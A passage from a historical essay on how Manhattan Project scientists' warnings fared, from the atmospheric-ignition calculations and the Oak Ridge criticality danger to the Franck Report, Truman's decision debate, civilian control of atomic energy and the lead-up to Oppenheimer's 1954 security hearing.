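LA-602 is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the first test, so it can't be the calculation that cleared the test. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein mentions an unpublished report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943, but he has seen only references to it. He thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar to LA-602's, but it isn't clear how complete that reasoning was.

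Bethe told Horgan that the danger never occurred to him at the test, where he worried only that a part he had helped design might fail. But according to CNM's *Testing the Bomb*, nobody yet considered the question settled in the fall of 1944. Bethe then calculated that the test would be safe, and Teller's revised figures agreed. "We all put our faith in Bethe", recalled Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test.

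Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that the physicists later played down their doubts. Future and Cosmos (2018), a blog that quotes the book, gives two of his main pieces of evidence. Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible, and David Hawkins, the Los Alamos historian, told Ellsberg that no calculation before the bombs exploded had shown the chance of ignition to be zero. Hawkins had written in his official history of 1947 that "science and common sense" ruled ignition out. His two statements may be consistent, because by 1947 he could draw on LA-602.

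Wiescher and Langanke point out that the calculations were made without any data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. LA-602 acknowledged this and called for more work. Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to get the data, which showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for.

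At the test site, the risk of igniting the atmosphere had become a joke to some people, but it frightened others. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. This annoyed Groves, as he recalled in a passage that Slashdot reprinted from a recent oral history. The physicist Emilio Segrè remembered being terrified that the air would catch fire, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. When the flash lasted longer than Conant expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

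The theorists were right. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that no bomb could ignite the earth's air or oceans. Igniting even an ocean with twenty times the actual share of heavy hydrogen would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. But Bethe's certainty in 1991 probably came from what physicists had learned since the test as well as what he knew in 1945.

### "Three in one million"

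Many retellings say that Compton set a limit on the risk. The claim comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* prints the passage. Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth was more than about three in one million, Buck wrote, and the calculation came out slightly lower. (Horgan's article gives the odds as one in three million, which is a slip.)

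Bethe denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities". The known calculations support him, since they compare energy produced with energy lost and yield no figure like three in a million. A probability could only describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and no surviving document shows them estimating that. The figure is also a little suspect because it falls just under the limit.

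In his Nautilus article, Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place. Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, including the remark that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The remark is therefore Compton's own, but Buck is the only source for the number. Compton might have mentioned a similar number to convey how small the risk was, and Buck might have turned it into a rule.

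As a rule, it would have been a strange one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million of killing them all equals an expected loss of

2.3 billion × 0.000003 = 6,900 lives.

Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators often act against a private company when its product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Under Buck's threshold, the government could have imposed three times that risk on everyone on earth without telling them.

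### Who checked the answer, and who could have stopped the test?

The physicists who checked Teller's warning were also building the bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits them with taking Teller seriously when other teams might have laughed at him. But secrecy ruled out outside review, and the physicists badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second team to study the problem independently, or assigned a group to make the best case for stopping.

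Ord supports this with a later mistake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, and it contributed more than the other form. He thinks the physicists should have been at least 99 percent sure that the ignition calculation contained no major error, and he doubts that people who could make the Bravo mistake had reached that level.

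The comparison is useful but has a limit. An error of a factor of three would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have mattered at the first test, because the bomb had only about a millionth of the necessary energy. Only an unknown process could have closed that gap. A second team might have thought of one, though it would have lacked the same data.

Groves and Oppenheimer could have stopped the test. *The Trinity Test* describes them at the control bunker discussing what to do if the rain did not clear, and they briefly postponed the explosion because of the weather. Bush and Conant were there too, and Conant at least knew of the ignition question. No evidence has come to light that anyone raised it with Stimson or Truman. Ellsberg complained to The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on earth. This was partly unfair, since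 by 1945 most of those who knew of the danger thought they had disproved it. But because no one came forward, a few people inside the project decided for everyone else how much certainty was enough.

No outsider could have gone to court, either. Johnson argues that American law still largely leaves federal agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments.

The first known warning from outside came in early 1946, before the Navy's underwater test of an atomic bomb. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize winner in physics, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared the public would turn against science if it learned the safety argument was flimsy. The director of Los Alamos forwarded his views to Groves on March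 13. Bethe's article appeared two days later, explaining to the public why water and air would not burn. Bethe said every new kind of bomb would need its own check, and in 1951 Teller asked another group to redo the calculation before the first large hydrogen bomb test.

### The tanks at Oak Ridge

The other technical warning concerned a much smaller accident, but it changed what people on the project did. The Oak Ridge plants were collecting uranium that contained more and more uranium-235. If workers put too much of it in one place, a chain reaction would start by itself. The reaction could kill everyone nearby with radiation and close the building, though it would not explode like a bomb.

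The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But much of the uranium at the plant was dissolved in water, and they did not know that this allowed a chain reaction with far less material than a bomb needs. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily.

Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the story in a lecture thirty years later. Oppenheimer sent Segrè to Oak Ridge to see how the work was going. The Army did not want to let him look around, but he insisted, and he saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution. He asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and nobody had told them not to.

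Theorists at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be stored in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer had told him that if the Army objected to his explaining neutrons to the engineers, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers had this information. In Feynman's telling, the senior officer thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers changed how they stored the uranium and redesigned parts of the plant.

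Feynman liked a good story and may have embellished the dialogue. But the danger was real, and compartmentalization had created it by keeping the people who handled the uranium from learning how it behaved. Oppenheimer's sentence worked because it made the officer responsible for any accident, but no one had an equivalent statement to use about the bombing of a city.

### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

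The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had better access to power than any other scientist who warned about the bomb's political effects. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant at Los Alamos. Bohr was sure that the Soviet Union would build a bomb too. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin's government about the project before they had a usable weapon, and to propose international control. He thought that if they waited until they had used the bomb, the offer would look like a threat and an arms race would follow. He did not propose handing over the design at the start.

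Bohr first reached Roosevelt indirectly, through the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, who came away believing the President was interested. Bohr then met Churchill in London on May 16, 1944, for about half an hour. The meeting went badly. Churchill spent part of it arguing with his adviser Lord Cherwell and did not see why a new bomb should change the principles of diplomacy. Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr on August 26, and let him think an approach to Moscow was possible.

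Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and signed a short secret agreement. It rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to reach an agreement on controlling it. It said the bomb might perhaps be used against Japan, after mature consideration, and the Japanese should be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. Its last paragraph called for inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill suggested confining Bohr, but stopped after Cherwell and others defended him.

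Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. But Bohr met Churchill first, and Ord probably gives Roosevelt too much credit. Roosevelt was charming to many visitors whose advice he did not take, and he signed the Hyde Park agreement himself. Ord is more persuasive when he says that the plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. However, Stalin might not have accepted inspectors.

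### Warnings from inside the government

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and Conant heard enough from Roosevelt to worry that he wanted a permanent Anglo-American monopoly. According to Burr, two historians trace their September 30 memorandum to Stimson to their concern about Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that such a monopoly could last. They told Stimson that hydrogen bombs might follow, that secrecy would not hold for long, and that the way to prevent an arms race was to exchange information internationally and allow inspection. Their position was close to Bohr's, but they wanted to wait until the bomb had been demonstrated before disclosing anything.

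Stimson took Bush and Conant's ideas seriously, and nobody investigated either man. In March 1945, Stimson discussed the choice between secrecy and international control with Roosevelt. Bush and Conant also pressed for an advisory group on these questions and got one, the Interim Committee. Theirs was the only political warning before Hiroshima that clearly changed something, although both men then supported the committee's advice to bomb Japan without warning.

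Compton received a similar warning in November 1944 from a committee at the Met Lab. Its chairman was Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, and its members included Fermi and Franck. The Jeffries report was mostly about the future of nuclear research and industry, but it also said that the American lead would not last, that a nuclear power might attack without warning, and that only an international authority with real power could prevent this. Compton had encouraged the study, so it went through the official channel with his support. The report had no visible effect on policy, and Franck had to make many of the same arguments again seven months later.

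Szilard got his hearing on May 28, 1945, with James Byrnes in South Carolina. He had gone to the White House with Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, a dean at the University of Chicago, and Truman's appointments secretary sent them to Byrnes. Szilard argued that revealing the bomb before the government had a postwar policy would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. According to Szilard, Byrnes replied that Groves had said there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes also thought that displaying the bomb might make the Russians easier to manage in Eastern Europe, and that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this last point "a terrible reason", because the money was gone whatever happened to Japan. Byrnes may have meant, more practically, that Congress would not fund further research without results, but that was no better reason for attacking a city.

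Byrnes wrote later that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had made a bad impression. Three days after the meeting, Byrnes took part in the Interim Committee's discussions of how to use the bomb. Szilard's meeting with Byrnes is a good example of why Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in a study of this period, conclude that technical experts can matter but "need to be politically savvy" (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

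Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy and a former Chicago financier, was a member of the Interim Committee. In a memorandum of June 27, he wrote that Japan should have two or three days' warning before the United States used the bomb, citing America's reputation for humanity and fair play. He also thought that Japan might be looking for a way to surrender, and he saw little to lose by trying to arrange one. He suggested that American representatives meet Japanese ones on the coast of China to describe the bomb, explain what the Soviet Union was likely to do and offer some assurance about the emperor.

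Harrison passed the memorandum to Stimson the next day. Bard left the government a few days later. According to later accounts, he also made his case to Truman in person, and Truman told him that he had considered the matter carefully, but the evidence for that conversation is thin. The Potsdam Declaration, issued a month later, mentioned neither the bomb nor the emperor.

| Who warned | Of what | By what route | Who heard it | What changed |
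|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller, 1942 | A bomb might ignite the air | Through Oppenheimer to Compton | Compton, Bethe and other theorists | Theorists checked the danger and the project continued |
| Segrè and Feynman, late in the war | Accidental chain reactions at Oak Ridge | Visits from Los Alamos, backed by Oppenheimer | Officers and engineers at the plant | The Army relaxed secrecy, and engineers changed storage and plant design |
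| Bohr, 1944 | An arms race with the Soviet Union | Well-placed friends, then personal meetings | Churchill and Roosevelt | They rejected his plan and ordered inquiries about him |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | The limits of secrecy, hydrogen bombs, an arms race | Memorandum to Stimson | Stimson | Helped bring about the Interim Committee |
| Jeffries committee, November 1944 | A temporary lead and surprise attack | Report to Compton | Compton | Nothing visible |
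| Szilard, Urey and Bartky, May 1945 | An arms race | White House, which sent them to Byrnes | Byrnes | Nothing |
| Bard, June 1945 | Attacking Japan without warning | Memorandum to Harrison, perhaps a talk with Truman | Stimson, perhaps Truman | Nothing visible |
| Bridgman, 1946 | Igniting the sea | Letter to Bethe | Bethe and Groves | Perhaps prompted LA-602; no known change to the tests |

### What the successful warnings had in common

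The ignition and Oak Ridge warnings had three advantages over the political ones. Physicists could calculate the danger, so officials did not have to trust anyone's judgment about Stalin. An accident would have hurt the project itself. The remedies also took little time. A few theorists did some calculations, and engineers moved some containers.

The ignition case is a weaker success than it looks, though. The check took little effort, but if it had found a real danger, the only remedy would have been to give up the bomb while Germany might still be building one. Compton said that he would have done so, but this was never tested because the check gave the answer everybody wanted. Oak Ridge is better evidence that the project could act on bad news. There, the Army gave up some of the secrecy it valued highly to protect a plant it could not do without.

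Bush and Conant don't fit the pattern well. Their warning was political, and the arms race they feared posed no threat to the wartime project. They got a hearing because they helped run the project and because they asked for planning, which would not delay the bomb. Bard was also an insider, and his proposal to warn Japan two or three days before using the bomb would have caused little delay. But officials believed that a warning would remove the shock they were counting on to end the war.

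The Einstein letter of 1939 fits even less well. Its warning about Germany was speculative and the remedy grew into the Manhattan Project, yet Roosevelt acted on it, though modestly at first. Ord describes how slowly the government responded. In 1941 the head of the American uranium committee filed away a British report that said a bomb was feasible, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. The government eventually did far more than Szilard and Einstein had asked.

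In 1943, some of the project's leading scientists also got a hearing for their worry that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material from a reactor. The scientists had almost no information about the German program, but they responded by studying how to make such a poison themselves, and stopped only when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

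Calculations therefore helped a warning get a hearing but were not essential, and high cost did not always stop officials from acting on one. It mattered more whether acting on the warning would help officials achieve what they already wanted. The Oak Ridge calculations protected the supply of uranium, and the fears about Germany were reasons to build more. Bohr, Szilard and Bard wanted officials to risk some of the bomb's advantage for a safer or more decent outcome, and even a private talk with the President did not persuade officials to do so.

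## Did the objections change policy, then or later?

The scientists' objections did not stop or delay the bombing of Hiroshima. Over the following year, many of the same people campaigned publicly and helped persuade Congress to take the bomb project away from the Army. Whether they could have achieved more in 1945 depends partly on how much of a decision President Truman made, which historians have debated since the 1960s.

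### If Truman had read the papers

Truman might not have finished the sixteen-page Franck Report. When Stimson and Groves briefed him on April 25, 1945, Groves brought a 23-page paper. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes.

Truman had also heard some of the argument already. In his three-page memorandum for that meeting, Stimson warned that the bomb might destroy modern civilization, that the American monopoly would not last, and that the United States had a moral responsibility for what followed. The Franck Report would have added the claim that a surprise attack on Japan would make the weapon harder to control afterward.

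The petition was short enough for Truman to read, but he probably thought he was already doing most of what it asked. On July 25 he wrote in his journal that the Allies would call on Japan to surrender, which they did the next day in the Potsdam Declaration. He was sure the Japanese would refuse, "but we will have given them the chance."

### Was there a decision to change?

Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's choice a decision not to override existing plans. Barton Bernstein similarly finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Burr contrasts both historians with Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who see "a real decision" between different forms of diplomacy and warfare.

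Walker's 1990 survey of the debate, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, sets out officials' reasons for using it. Bernstein thinks Truman inherited from Roosevelt a project with great momentum and the belief that the bomb was a legitimate weapon. He examined five alternatives: a demonstration, softer surrender terms, following up Japanese peace feelers, waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war, and relying on conventional weapons. Officials thought each was riskier or less promising than the bomb. They also hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with, but Bernstein considers this a bonus.

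Alperovitz argues that Truman knew he could end the war without the bomb and used it mainly to impress the Soviet government. In his view, a promise to let Japan keep its emperor and a Soviet declaration of war would have been enough. He cites Truman's wish to delay meeting Stalin until after the bomb test, and decoded cables that showed Japan was looking for a way out of the war. Walker found no scholar who accepted this thesis in full, though nearly all agreed that officials considered the Soviet Union. Sherwin's view was closer to Bernstein's than Burr's pairing suggests. In 1975 he wrote that the main motive was to end the war quickly and that officials never seriously questioned using the bomb, though he later gave more weight to diplomacy.

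On either view, the scientists' papers would probably have changed little. If Bernstein is right, Truman needed a compelling reason to interfere with a plan already in motion, and the prospect of an arms race some years away was unlikely to be one. If Alperovitz is right, Truman was weighing alternatives, but he would have taken a warning that the bomb would alarm Moscow as evidence that it would work as intended.

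Truman's writings from Potsdam are the best evidence for choosing between the two accounts, but they offer some support for both. After Stalin promised to attack Japan in mid-August, Truman noted, "Fini Japs when that comes about." This suggests he knew the bomb was unnecessary. But he also told his wife that Soviet entry would end the war a year sooner, so he may have expected a long war without it. On the same day as that letter, he wrote in his diary that Japan would give up before the Russians came in, once the bomb appeared over its homeland. He sounds hopeful and unsure, which fits Bernstein's account better than a carefully planned strategy against Moscow.

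Walker himself takes a middle position. According to Wellerstein's summary in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (2013), Walker holds that officials took the bomb's use for granted, wanted above all to end the war, and saw postwar power as a further benefit.

The political scientist Leon Sigal suggests that nobody challenged the assumption because Groves wanted to justify the project's cost and so avoided giving Truman alternatives that might upset the plans. Walker finds this plausible, but points out that it doesn't explain why Truman and Stimson failed to take more control.

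### What did Truman think the target was?

In 2013 Wellerstein thought that asking what Truman had in mind was the wrong question, but in 2025 he published a book about it. He argues that Truman did not understand that the first target was a city, and did not expect a second bomb so soon after the first. He told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he has seen no evidence from that period that Truman even saw the order to drop the bombs.

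The argument rests largely on Kyoto, Japan's old capital and the planners' first choice of target. Stimson wanted to spare it, and on July 24 he told Truman that destroying it might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. The next day Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Bernstein and others have suggested that Truman either misunderstood the weapon or was deceiving himself. Wellerstein thinks Truman sincerely believed that he had chosen a military base over a city.

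If so, the scientists could have told Truman something he did not know, but Szilard's final petition would not have informed him of it. The July 3 version had referred to destroying Japanese cities, and the eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge had asked for limits specifically on attacking cities. The milder July 17 version mentions cities only as possible victims of a future arms race.

Truman's behavior after Nagasaki gives this theory some support. On August 10 he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He was evidently able to intervene, and willing to once he knew the number of dead. But Japan had just offered to surrender, so he had much less to lose by stopping than he would have had in July. Stimson had also told Truman on June 6 that he had doubts about bombing cities, which gave Truman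 some reason to ask what this bomb would hit. Wellerstein's theory explains the journal entry well, but it assumes that Truman showed remarkably little curiosity.

Kyoto is also the clearest case of an objection changing how the United States used the bomb. Stimson's reason, like one of the Franck Report's, concerned the attack's effect on postwar relations. But Stimson was Secretary of War, could appeal to Truman in person at Potsdam, and asked for a different target without seeking a delay. Groves still regarded the request as interference. The planners replaced Kyoto with Nagasaki on the target list.

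### Clifford's recollection

Clark Clifford, who became one of Truman's closest advisers after the war, gave the most direct testimony that Truman had considered a demonstration. In his 1991 memoirs, quoted by Gest, Clifford wrote that Truman was in Potsdam or at sea during the critical weeks, so nobody presented him with a full argument for a demonstration. But Truman later told Clifford that he had thought about it and concluded that it would not be enough after such a terrible war.

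This is a secondhand recollection published 46 years after the event, and Truman's accounts were inconsistent. In a speech he drafted in December 1945, he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said that he and Stimson had weighed it prayerfully. Years later he told reporters it was not a decision anyone had to worry about, because the bomb was just a bigger gun.

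Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, warns against using postwar statements as evidence of what people believed before Hiroshima. He found no good evidence that commanders such as Eisenhower and Admiral William Leahy, who later criticized the bombing, had opposed it beforehand. The same caution should apply to Truman's memories.

Truman might have heard about an alternative on a few occasions. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, recalled proposing at a White House meeting on June 18 that the United States offer to let Japan keep its emperor and then, if necessary, tell Japan about the bomb. McCloy said Truman was interested but Byrnes was opposed. The surviving minutes do not record this exchange, and in another account McCloy asked why they should not use the bomb. Ralph Bard's supposed talk with Truman is even more doubtful, since Bard later denied it and the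 White House appointment logs support him.

Stimson's 1947 *Harper's* article defending the bombing gave the impression that officials had carefully considered the alternatives. McGeorge Bundy, who helped write it, admitted four decades later that it overstated how carefully they had done so.

Truman probably considered a demonstration, but briefly and without hearing the best case for it. Clifford's reason for not holding one, that it would not have been enough, is the same one the Scientific Panel gave Stimson. Nothing in Clifford's account suggests that Truman considered the Franck committee's main reason for a demonstration, which was to build trust for a postwar agreement.

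### Undelivered, late or rejected

The petition failed because officials did not deliver it to the President, to whom it was addressed. A private route to him would have solved the delivery problem.

The Franck Report and the petition also arrived after the decisions they were meant to influence, partly because compartmentalization had hidden the plans from the Chicago scientists. But Bohr and the Jeffries committee had warned earlier, in 1944, and they did not change the policy either.

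The most serious obstacle was that Byrnes, Stimson and the Scientific Panel all knew at least the outline of the scientists' case and disagreed with it. Even if the papers had reached Truman, he would very likely have asked Stimson and Byrnes for advice. Delivering the papers directly to Truman would have helped most if Wellerstein is right that he lacked a basic fact his advisers had not made clear to him.

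Persuading Truman to wait could also have cost many lives. Bernstein cites an estimate that the war was killing about 100,000 people a week, many of them civilians in countries Japan occupied. If the war had continued from mid-August to the end of October, that would mean

11 weeks × 100,000 = 1.1 million deaths.

The estimate is uncertain, and a demonstration followed by a short ultimatum might not have delayed the end of the war nearly that long. Bernstein himself thinks softer terms and Soviet entry into the war, along with continued bombing and blockade, might well have brought surrender before November.

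### The scientists go public

On August 9, 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Colonel Nichols told Oak Ridge residents in the local newspaper that the bomb "must be kept our weapon alone" and that they were to reveal nothing beyond the official releases. The scientists were already organizing. Gest remembered an association at the Clinton Laboratories by early 1945, and scientists in Chicago, Los Alamos and elsewhere had their own by that autumn. In November the local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December.

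The scientists first opposed a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Gosling notes that the Interim Committee had been considering legislation since at least June. War Department lawyers turned its ideas into a draft, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October. The May-Johnson bill would have created a powerful part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and set long prison terms for breaking its secrecy rules. May's committee held one day of hearings and heard only from supporters. Scientists complained to newspapers and members of Congress, and the committee reopened the hearings for another day, when Szilard testified against the bill.

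The scientists were divided, as they had been in June. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, urged Congress to pass the bill. The dissenters, who had depended on the panel to represent them in June, could now speak to Congress themselves.

The Senate set up a special committee under Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, with the physicist Edward Condon as its scientific adviser. Groves appeared before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on November 28. He asked for an independent commission with complete authority over atomic energy, subject only to Congress and the President, but did not say that its members should be civilians. When the senators asked about radiation, he replied that doctors said it was "a very pleasant way to die". The senators did not have to rely on the Army for their facts, because Condon advised them and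 other physicists were free to testify.

Groves also complained that he was losing key people every day because Congress had not settled the project's future. The scientists had some bargaining power because, with the war over, they could go back to their universities.

McMahon introduced a rival bill in December to create a full-time civilian commission, and Truman supported it. In March 1946 McMahon's committee voted to give the military a broad right to review the commission's work. The Federation and its allies in churches, unions and civic groups organized a mass campaign of letters and telegrams, and the senators agreed to a weaker provision. Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, and the new commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

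The public campaign also gave the Franck Report a much larger audience. After the *Bulletin* printed it in May 1946, the broadcaster Raymond Swing discussed it on national radio. Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* describes Stimson's *Harper's* article as an attempt to silence such criticism. In 1945 officials could file the scientists' papers away, but they thought a public debate required an answer.

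### What did they win?

In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen lists what the Chicago scientists wanted: a preview of the bomb for Japan, an end to official secrecy in science, no arms race, and international control. He also says they believed civilians should make the major decisions openly and democratically. By the end of 1946 they had a civilian commission but little of the openness they wanted, and they had achieved none of their four main aims.

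Secrecy remained strict. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic information, Congress tightened the McMahon bill's secrecy rules. The final law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. These rules were close to the ones the scientists had opposed in the May-Johnson bill.

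International control failed too. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. By the end of the year agreement looked unlikely. The Franck Report had predicted this kind of distrust, though Stalin might have refused inspection even without it.

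### How much of the victory was theirs?

Civilian control was a limited victory, because the War Department had itself proposed handing the project to a commission. The argument was mainly about who would sit on the commission, how much power the military would have and how far the President could control the commission.

The scientists also had strong allies. McMahon wanted to lead on the issue, and White House officials disliked the May-Johnson bill because it would have made the commission too independent of the President. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* describes Truman as horrified by the bombings and says he tried to keep the weapon under his own authority in the hope of preventing its use. He went further than the public debate required by assigning the bombs themselves to the civilian commission, which Wellerstein (2025) says shocked the military. According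 to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, he then refused most of the military's requests to have them back, because he thought of the bomb as a weapon for killing "women and children and unarmed people".

But Truman had seemed willing to accept the May-Johnson bill in October 1945, so his feelings about the bomb would not necessarily have produced a different law. The scientists' clearest contribution was to stop Congress from passing that bill before most members had heard any objection to it, which gave McMahon and the White House time to develop an alternative. The scientists' later lobbying probably helped limit the military's role, though its effect is hard to separate from that of their allies' work. Hansen goes too far when he credits the system they fostered with helping prevent any further use of nuclear weapons in war. Truman's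 revulsion and, later, the fear of retaliation are at least as likely to explain why none have been used since.

The law the scientists had campaigned for also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people given access to the secrets it protected. The commission applied that standard to Oppenheimer in 1954.

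## What did the Oppenheimer hearing punish, and what did it do to later advice?

In June 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer signed the advice that helped officials set aside the Franck Report. By October 1949 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and that month he signed its warning against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after a hearing that covered this warning and his old Communist friendships, the Commission took away his security clearance, which he needed for secret work.

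The Chicago scientists had volunteered their opinion in 1945. Oppenheimer's committee gave its opinion because the Commission asked for it.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and the Commission wanted to know whether to respond with an "all-out" effort on a far more powerful weapon. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, while the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. The eight first heard from intelligence officials, the State Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of them would endorse the effort.

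In its 1949 report, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, which it called the "super", but not nuclear weapons in general. It also asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once one did, adding more of its fuel, heavy hydrogen, would make the explosion as large as anyone liked.

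The committee's figures show why the members saw it as a weapon against cities. They expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds:

100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100.

A single super could therefore devastate hundreds of square miles, and few targets other than a large city are that big. Most of the energy would be wasted on smaller targets, and the members doubted that the super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

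All eight agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment, but attached two separate opinions on how firmly to renounce the weapon. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and that American restraint could set an example and limit the totality of war. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

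Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language, calling the super "an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed a more conditional policy, in which the President would invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

The majority's hope of leading by example was the weakest part of the advice, because Stalin's government had shown little sign of following American examples. The majority also thought it far from certain that the Russians would have a super within a decade, but the Soviet Union exploded a bomb containing fusion fuel in less than four years. Fermi and Rabi's plan depended less on goodwill, and little would have been lost by trying it. The argument about retaliation supported both plans. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore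 weapons laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition was basically correct.

The advice went through the proper channel. The Commission attached it to its own report (printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), in which it said that it could not finally resolve the question itself. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and other supporters of the bomb lobbied hard against the advice, as did Lewis Strauss, a former banker who was one of the five commissioners. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

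Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in 1951. Oppenheimer then stopped objecting and later testified that the new program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

### From Borden's letter to the charges

By 1953 Oppenheimer had made several enemies. In 1949 he had ridiculed Strauss's fear of exporting radioactive isotopes, telling a congressional committee that isotopes were less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. He had annoyed the Air Force, which wanted to rely on large bombs and long-range bombers, by supporting small battlefield weapons and air defense. He had also urged officials to tell the public more about the arms race. Strauss became chairman of the Commission in the summer of 1953, after telling President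 Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. These details come from *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case.

In a letter to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover on November 7, 1953, William Borden, a former staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, concluded that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of his facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a security threat. A security official at the Atomic Energy Commission called the letter a rehash of old material.

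Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's access to secrets on December 3. In his abridged edition of the hearing transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg (2002) thinks the administration worried less about Oppenheimer than about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who could have used the letter to accuse Eisenhower of protecting a Communist.

On December 21, Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges. Nichols had forwarded the Szilard petition in 1945, when he was an Army colonel. They gave Oppenheimer about a day to decide whether to resign quietly or ask for a hearing. He refused to resign because that would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve the government.

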